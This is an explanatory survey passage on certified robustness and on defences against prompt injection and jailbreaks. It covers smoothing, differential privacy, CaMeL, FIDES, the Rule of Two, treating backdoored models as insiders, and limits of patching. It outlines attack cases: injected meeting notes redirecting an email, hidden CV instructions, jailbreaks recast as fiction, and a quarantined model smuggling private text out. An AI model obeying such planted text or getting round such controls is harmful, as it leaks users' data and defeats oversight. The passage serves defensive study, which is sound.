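Interval bounds instead track a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose pixel a can lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and pixel b between 0.5 and 0.7. A neuron that computes 2a − b must then lie between 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The next layer starts from these ranges. If the lowest possible score of the winning label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the answer is certified. The ranges tend to grow too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons compute a and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Developers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow, and the method needs too much time and memory for the largest networks.

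### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate at least as large as the budget. The figures below for networks with bounded sensitivity come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and those for smoothing come from Cohen and colleagues. The largest of the networks with bounded sensitivity has 2 billion parameters. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the full ImageNet test has 1,000.

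| Dataset and method | Ordinary accuracy | Budget (length of change) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for a larger budget | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
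| ImageNet, smoothing | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The budgets are small. A length of 0.14 allows an attacker to change 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255. If the attacker could move every value by 8 steps, as in much research on adversarial training, the length would be 1.74, about 12 times as large.

Ordinary accuracy falls sharply on ImageNet. The best LipNeXt network classifies 57% of photographs correctly, compared with 88.6% for the unprotected classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing also loses accuracy, although part of its gap from the unprotected classifier comes from the older base network that Cohen and colleagues used. At a budget of 1.0, their 2019 result is still well above LipNeXt's because smoothing does not restrict how the base network is built.

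Smoothing takes much more computation to run. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying all 50,000 test photographs this way at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Most researchers therefore test at most 1,000 images. A prediction without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. With bounded sensitivity, most of the computation happens during training. The largest LipNeXt network needs about 18 minutes for each pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight high-end processors, but once trained, it certifies an image in a single run.

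Smoothing is getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the number of network runs from 2,000 to 51, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits the rate of wrong certificates over many inputs rather than the risk for each one. Hu and colleagues object that even standard smoothing, with an error rate of up to 0.1%, is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. At that rate, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates would be wrong on average.

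### Why smoothing struggles with many dimensions

Many attacks change every pixel slightly, and smoothing gives poor guarantees against them. A change of ε to each of d numbers has length ε√d, so a certified length R guarantees a budget of only R/√d per number. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing's best results for per-pixel budgets come from this conversion. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and its square root is 388. A certified length of 1 therefore covers a change of 1/388 to every value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

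To certify the common budget of 8/255 per value, the radius would have to be 388 × 8/255 = 12.2. If 90% of the noisy copies get the right label, R = 1.28σ, so σ would have to be about 9.5. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that much noise would hide the picture. Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Avrim Blum and collaborators proved in 2020 that any noise that certifies a budget of ε per value, whatever the base classifier, must grow in typical size in proportion to ε√d.

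The barrier exists even for images as small as those in CIFAR-10, so high resolution alone does not explain it. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise, because noise in neighbouring pixels partly cancels out. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels would shrink the photograph to 32 by 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and cut the noise from 9.5 to about 1.4, which is still more than the whole range from black to white. The barrier applies to certificates based on votes alone, and a method that uses more information about the network could do better. Interval bounds, for example, work directly with a budget per pixel, but they are hard to apply to large networks.

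### Proofs about the training data

Some proofs limit what attackers can learn about training data or achieve by corrupting it. Differential privacy puts a number on how much one record may change the model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and M(D) is the model trained on D, it requires that for every set S of possible models

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S)

Here ε limits privacy loss and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping each record's effect on every training step and adding noise. They often prove a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure.

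Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain patient's record was or wasn't used to train the model. Access to the model can shift these odds by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the odds rise from 1 to at most 2.72, so the attacker's confidence can't exceed 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. The bound holds for every method of membership inference, however much computing power the attacker has. It weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, it allows confidence of up to 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing.

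The same inequality gives some protection against poisoning, because one inserted record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For k records, the factor is at most e^(kε). With ε = 1 and the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, this bound is e²⁵⁰, so the guarantee is useless there.

Having models vote after training them on separate parts of the data protects better against poisoning. A developer assigns each example to one part by a fixed rule based on its content, trains a model on each part, and takes the most common answer. An inserted example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose the correct answer has 180 votes and the runner-up has 50. Each vote an attacker moves to the runner-up narrows the lead of 130 by 2, so the correct answer still wins after 64 inserted examples, or 65 if the developer breaks ties in its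 favor.

The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. If CIFAR-10 is split into 250 parts, each model gets only 200 of the 50,000 training images. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the right answer would need to lead by more than 500 votes, which would require more than 500 separately trained models. This would be far too expensive for a large language model.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

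Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security and may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest one with a different label, but not whether the input's own label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label, with 75% of the votes, receives a certificate for every input. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one.

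Brau and colleagues agree that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy accounts for this in tests by counting only correct answers, but the correct answers are not known when a system is in use. A certificate still helps if the attacker's budget is known. Suppose attackers can change an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64. The original must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. The attack therefore did not change the answer, though the model may have mislabelled both images. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers who stay within the budget.

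They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, which narrows the search. They recommend giving only trusted people access to the certificates. This has little downside for the defender, but it can't work for a model with public weights, because attackers can compute the certificates themselves.

The program that issues the certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable flaws in the published code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that percentage allowed. A common source of error is estimating L with a procedure that approaches it from below. If the procedure stops too early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too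 large. Programmers can fix such flaws, and Tobler and others have built a certifier whose code they formally verified.

The more basic objection is that certificates cover only changes within a set mathematical distance, while attackers can change whatever they like. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, so the new version may count as far from the original even though it looks the same. Stickers on a road sign or a different camera angle may also fall outside the certified distance. In text, deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, so a certificate that covered it would guarantee the wrong behaviour. A certificate based on meaning would need an exact rule for which images still show, for example, a cup, and nobody has such a rule.

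Defenders of certificates can reply that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. That is a reason to state the budget plainly, but it doesn't weaken the proofs. A stronger reply is that some budgets do match what attackers control. Voting over parts of the data withstands 65 inserted examples and differential privacy covers a person's record, regardless of what the examples or record contain. The objection applies mainly to certificates for inputs, where researchers chose distance because it is easy to calculate with.

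### What researchers have certified for language models

The methods for images don't carry over easily to language models. Attention multiplies numbers computed from the input by one another, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. A network that uses attention therefore has no finite L unless its designers replace that step. Brau and colleagues know of no such network certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. For text, researchers usually count changed characters or words instead of measuring length.

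*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to jailbreaks by deleting tokens at random instead of adding noise. The method keeps the fixed parts of the prompt, makes many copies with different tokens missing from the rest, and combines the results. Suppose the rest has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20. If an attacker changes one token, the changed token appears in 20% of the copies. A model that refused 75% of the copies before the change must then refuse at least 55%, which is still a majority. If the attacker changes three tokens, 49% of the copies contain at least one of them, so the guarantee fails. With 20 changed tokens, over 99% of the copies are affected.

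In tests on Llama 3, this defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Those success rates apply only to the attacks tested. The proof covers only changes to a limited number of tokens, so it doesn't apply when a user rewrites the whole request as a scene in a novel, which changes nearly all of them.

Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 95% in each turn, the guarantee falls to 60% after ten turns (0.95¹⁰) and 8% after fifty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and treating moves between groups as the main danger. In their example, the guarantee after 20 turns rises from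 12% to 24%. They prove that no better general bound exists without an assumption of this kind about how conversations develop.

Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing up to five changed characters per message. They also tested attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several innocent-looking messages. The models stayed safe at rates above the calculated bounds, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't cover these multi-message attacks, which rely on the meaning of the messages. They also estimated the safety probabilities from samples of conversations, so the bounds are only as reliable as those estimates.

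Prompt injection is even harder to fit into this framework. A certificate needs an original input to measure the attacker's changes against. When an assistant reads a stranger's web page, the attacker may have written all of it, so there is no original to compare it with.

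## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

A stranger's text can mislead a language model in too many ways for any rule to describe, but a company can write a rule about what its assistant may do, such as never emailing a customer's file to an outside address. Some researchers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what its output can do. This is possible because a language model only produces text. When it writes a command to send an email, another program has to carry out the command, and that program can block the email.

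The harm a deceived model can do depends on the authority its owner gives it. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Marking every token inside the model

A model might need less supervision if its architecture recorded where every token came from. Role markers record this only at the edges of each section, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that such a signal is likely to fade in a long text. They give each of four roles (system prompt, user, outside data and the model's own output) its own list of numbers, and add that list to the embedding of every token in the role. The model therefore receives different numbers for "send" in a web page than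 for "send" in the system prompt. The software assigns roles by source, so outsiders can't change the role of their text. On two benchmarks, the method raised average resistance to attacks by up to 15.75% and 18.68%.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of data tokens by splitting each one into pairs of numbers and turning every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). If the embedding of "send" starts with 0.3 and 0.8 in an instruction, it starts with −0.8 and 0.3 in data such as a web page. The rotation preserves how data tokens relate to one another, so a trained model can adapt to it with brief fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned six small open models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

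The rotation cut the average success rate of prompt injection from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks and from 45% to 36% on another, compared with the same models using only role markers and a warning in the prompt. Wu and colleagues' method hardly helped on average in this comparison, which conflicts with the gains they had reported both with and without attacks in the training data.

With the rotation, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer on. The internal states for trusted and untrusted text evidently need not overlap here, contrary to what Pant and colleagues had assumed. Many attacks still worked, because the architecture doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in rotated text, and what the later layers do with the information about the source depends on training. That information does affect the model's behavior,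 since the model followed injected text almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave the text instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings.

The software also has to identify in advance which text is data. That is easy for an email program, but harder for a chatbot whose user pastes in a letter and asks for help with its contents. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, in which the roles were clear.

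### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as email. The quarantined model reads text from strangers and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, they proceed as follows:

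1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. If the email contains an order to delete the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot delete anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only after checking that the answer is from a fixed list of categories.

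Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's output can also mislead the user. In one of his examples, the model encodes private text as a meaningless-looking string and outputs instructions to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey.

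### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

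Their system, CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes this program before anyone opens the notes, so the notes can't influence the plan. For the request about Bob, the program would have these steps:

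1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Email the document to that address.

A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its label, so the address carries the label of the notes. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or blocks the action based on the tool, its inputs and their labels.

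Suppose several people can edit the notes. The policy lets the assistant send a document if the recipient is in the user's contacts and already has permission to read it. Otherwise, the user has to approve the message. An attacker who edits the notes could try the following:

| What the attacker writes in the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| An order to forward every file to an outsider | The plan has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools, so no files go out |
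| An outsider's address in place of Bob's | The policy stops the message and asks the user |
| The address of Carol, a contact who may read the document | The policy permits the message, and Carol gets the document instead of Bob |
| The name of another document that Bob may read | The policy permits the message, and Bob gets the wrong document |

The two-model pattern already stops the forwarding order, and CaMeL adds protection against the outsider's address. Neither design stops the last two attacks, because CaMeL enforces the policy but can't check what the user meant. The policy still limits the damage, since only people already entitled to read a document can receive it. A stricter policy could accept only an address that the user typed or chose from the contacts, but the user would then have to look up Bob's address, which is part of the task they gave the assistant.

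Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) settings where attackers can insert malicious text. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. To get useful results, they had to add descriptions of what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages, needed the same descriptions and describes writing them as a modest, one-time job.

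If CaMeL's interpreter and labels are correct, an attacker can't make it take an action that its policy forbids, even if the attack deceives its models. This makes CaMeL a structural defence, like a parameterised query, but it enforces only the rules that somebody has written into the policy.

### FIDES and the cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's planner commits to a program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses one step at a time and can therefore react to what its tools return. Each value in FIDES has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from several values is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cai may read one report, and Ben, Cai and Dee may read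 another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of both.

In a simple agent that labels data as trusted or untrusted, reading a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks every later action that has consequences. FIDES avoids this by replacing only the untrusted parts of a tool's output with variable names. The planner can still read the trusted parts, and it can query a quarantined model about the rest.

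Some requests require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. The planner needs a yes or no, so the quarantined model may return only one of those answers. An attacker can cause a false "yes" but can't use the answer to give the planner new instructions. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. The attacker could still add a false meeting to the calendar. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

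The tests used GPT-4o and attacks that named the tools the agent should misuse. Of these, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. Another defence, in which the model first discards the tools it doesn't need, let 20 through. FIDES let 21 through without a policy and none with a policy.

That zero depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they marked as untrusted every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks use, such as the body of an email, but a company doesn't know which fields its future attackers will use. Second, they excluded three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring program counted as successes, because the software had in fact blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack changed only text.

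The policy also stopped the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent (using GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and a policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with a policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

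FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent under a policy, except in travel, where the policy blocked little. Its completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary agent without one. CaMeL's loss was seven points, but the two teams used different labels, policies and models, so the figures don't show which design is better.

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Without a policy, it came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent across all tasks. A better model can't recover the rest of the loss, because in many of the banking tasks the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as making a payment. An attacker may have written that file, and Costa and colleagues intended the policy to block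 the agent from obeying it.

### Rules for choosing a design

A developer can restrict an agent to a few tasks rather than build one for every task. The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they use present-day language models. It describes several restricted designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

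The most restrictive design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Another gives each untrusted document to a separate copy of the model, which can return only a limited answer. If a recruiter used this design to score CVs, a hidden instruction in one CV might raise that candidate's score, but couldn't lower anyone else's or make the system send an email. Other designs, such as CaMeL, fix the plan before the agent reads any data.

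Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an email assistant can read messages from strangers, access private emails and send messages without approval, a malicious message can trick it into sending private emails to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by having a person approve each message to an unknown recipient. An agent's access can also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then open private files, provided it loses its connection to the outside before it opens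 them.

The rule requires no interpreter or labels, but it is cruder than CaMeL. It treats the whole agent as tainted once it has read untrusted text, whereas CaMeL tracks individual values and can still allow a message to a recipient the user chose. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

### Successors in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The screen may show a malicious web page, so the planner can't look at it and has to prepare for whatever might appear. In the January 2026 paper, these plans average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls on AgentDojo. They also contain about 40 branching points, and at about 24 of them a language model's answer determines which branch the agent takes. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but a fake button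 or message on the screen might send the agent down a branch that the user didn't want.

Other successors make the checks stricter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *AgentCap* (2026) authorises each tool call separately. Its evaluation applies the same checks to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, which differ in how easily attackers can deceive them.

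*Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a test especially suited to this approach. The researchers insert the attacker's command directly into the agent's stream of tool calls, as if the model had already been deceived. This tests the surrounding software independently of the model's own resistance. Some of these attacks fail even without a defence, for example because the agent hasn't yet loaded the data that the attacker wants. A low success rate with a defence therefore means little unless the researchers also report the rate without it.

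AI companies now give their customers similar advice. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system but doesn't determine what it is allowed to do there. It tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that the safest agents are the least useful. People want an assistant to read a message and act on it, and these designs prevent that when the message comes from a stranger. The loss of usefulness depends heavily on the kind of work. In the classification by Costa and colleagues, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. An agent that sorts and summarises mail loses little,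 but one that pays incoming bills may lose most of its function. A company can limit the loss by having a person approve payments, or by trusting documents from a sender whose identity it can verify.

Policies also take work. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he has enough trouble thinking through such policies himself. For FIDES, however, three general policies covered all of AgentDojo's tools. Some systems have a model write the policy for each task. This saves labour, but any mistake in the policy becomes a mistake in the defence, and an attacker must not be able to influence the text the model bases the policy on.

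The labels need similar care. FIDES assumes that only an email's sender and recipients are allowed to read it, although the sender may have shared its contents with others. A wrong label can block a harmless action or allow a harmful one, and the policy cannot detect the error.

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user, who may stop reading the questions. If an assistant asks 50 times a day and an attack comes once a year, the user sees more than 18,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Willison warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and both Meta and the CaMeL team list this as a limitation. Labels can reduce the number of questions, because the system doesn't need to ask about a message to a recipient the user typed. They can also give the user a better reason to pause, since "This address comes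 from notes that six people can edit" is more informative than "Send this email?" But an attack still succeeds if the user approves it.

Some attacks don't require a forbidden action. An email can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and every policy check will pass because the user asked for a summary. A stricter policy could accept only trusted text, but then the agent couldn't summarise strangers' emails.

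Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden instructions. The study also found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many systems sort a CV into fields, such as skills and education, before scoring it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help against a candidate who invents a degree, because the false claim is data. Designers can only limit how the system uses the score, for instance by having it decide which CVs a person reads first instead of which candidates to reject.

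Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent visits a public website only if a confidential email says that a merger has gone ahead. The website's owner learns about the merger from the visit, although the agent never sent any confidential text. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would block nearly every outside action after the agent has read something confidential. Such a leak usually reveals much less than a stolen document would, but even one bit, such as whether a merger has gone ahead, can be valuable.

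Defenders of these designs can reply that a misleading summary is easier to remedy than a stolen file, because a person can still check the original. This applies when a user reads the summary before acting on it, but not to a jailbreak in which the text itself is the harm.

### Models as possible insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has applied the same argument to models that go wrong for any reason. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), he argues that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or be compromised even if they mean no harm. Companies already verify these employees' identities, limit their access and log their actions. Nadella wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and says that assurances from a model's developer don't relieve its user of responsibility.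 His seven rules include "trust the model the least" and having an emergency brake, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

This argument also applies to the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because a program that blocks sending customer files to outsiders will do so whether a web page or a backdoor prompted the attempt. The protection is weaker than against prompt injection, however. CaMeL keeps strangers' text away from its planner, but if the planner has a backdoor, the attacker can influence the plan, and only the policy limits what the model can do. A compromised planner could then choose the most damaging actions that the policy allows. The company would have to write its policy to withstand an attacker looking for gaps, which is much harder than writing one for a model that occasionally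 misreads an email.

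## Do patches stop more than the attack that prompted them?

A policy like CaMeL's can stop a deceived assistant from emailing a file, but it can't stop a model from writing something harmful or misreading a photograph. Developers mostly respond to those failures with patches. Repeated patching should eventually make a system hard to attack if each patch also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, but if each patch stops only the attack that prompted it, developers will always be fixing attacks after they have worked.

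### How patching a model differs from patching code

A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by adding a length check to the lines of code that cause it, and the rest of the program runs as before. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, point out that a model rarely contains such a local mistake, because it was shaped by data rather than by a programmer's instructions. Its developers can instead retrain it or put a filter around it. Most patches to models are closer to what *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) calls a mitigation, which only reduces a flaw's impact, than to a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system.

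Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the attack. The spam message padded with "meeting", "attached" and "invoice" scored −0.5 and got past the simple spam filter. If the developer changes the weight of "meeting" from −2 to −1, the message scores 0.5 and the filter catches it. But a genuine email about a meeting on lottery funding, which used to score 0 and reach the inbox, now scores 1 and counts as spam. The spammer can still get past the filter by writing "attached" twice, which lowers the spam message's score to −1.

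Large models have the same difficulty. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist small changes. It lowered accuracy from 79% to 62%, needed extra training on more than a billion images, and still failed against more than half of the attacks. They add that protection against one attack can make another easier. For example, a classifier that is harder to stop from detecting a real tank may be easier to trick into detecting tanks that aren't there. Cost can also prevent a fix, as when OpenAI noticed a bug that affected GPT-3 and decided that the problem did not justify an estimated $4.6 million for retraining.

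Even a finished patch may take a long time to reach users. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) explains that other software often depends on a model's stored outputs, so a company has to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one has processed enough data. The same attack may also still work on the new model, since attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data.

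### Few flaws or an endless supply

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether patching can use up the flaws in ordinary software. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* quotes Dan Geer, who argues that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has "no detectable value". In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that if flaws are plentiful, defenders and attackers will mostly find different ones, so patching the flaws that defenders find barely hinders attackers.

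The rate of discovery offers a way to tell which case applies. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, uses a standard model in which the number of flaws found per year is

N · b · e^(−bt)

where N is the total number of flaws, b measures how quickly people find them, and t is the time since release. With 100 flaws and b = 0.5, people find them at a rate of 50 a year at first, 18 a year after two years and 4 a year after five. If the rate stays constant instead, the supply is effectively infinite. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate for the programs he studied. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did find a decline in the operating system OpenBSD, though a later analysis with more data showed that it began later and was slower than he had first estimated. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered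 Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern program in use always has more.

The rate can also fall just because the searchers have run out of ideas. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that a new AI model had found. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, it fixed 423 security flaws that month, up from a previous record of 76. Some of the flaws were up to 20 years old. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite". It argues that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part is correct, and that an expert could have found everything the AI did.

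This argument doesn't carry over to a neural network, which nobody designed part by part. It isn't clear how to count a network's flaws. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings, so a single photograph has about 10^3,780 versions. A fragile classifier may get a vast number of them wrong, and a developer can't block them one by one. A patch is useful only to the extent that training extends its effect to attacks the developer hasn't seen.

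There is little reason to patch a flaw if the patch stops only the attack that prompted it. Lohn and Hoffman note that the British government sees "no security benefit" in fixing a single flaw in inherently vulnerable software. Schneier was less pessimistic. He thought flaws were plentiful but argued that structural defences, meaning tools and coding practices that remove whole classes of flaws, greatly improve security.

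### Image defences that beat only the known attacks

Researchers who tested published image defences with new attacks usually broke them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several weak defences combined were not significantly stronger than each one alone. ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine defences that claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

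Seven of the nine defences worked by spoiling the gradient that attackers follow. A defence might, for example, round every brightness value before classifying the image. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary attack gets stuck. But misclassified images still exist, and because rounding hardly alters an image, the attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. With methods of this sort, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Without adversarial training, those six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

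Researchers improved their tests in response. Almost none of the defences published in 2017 had faced adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most left the classifier no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. Tramèr's team used only existing techniques, and found that the original teams had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen original teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

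Few of these defences were strictly patches, because their designers hoped to stop attacks in general. But the designers tested them against existing attacks, and the defences often stopped little else. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that these tests were too weak, and they accept that some versions of the techniques may still improve robustness.

### Repeated patching in the game of Go

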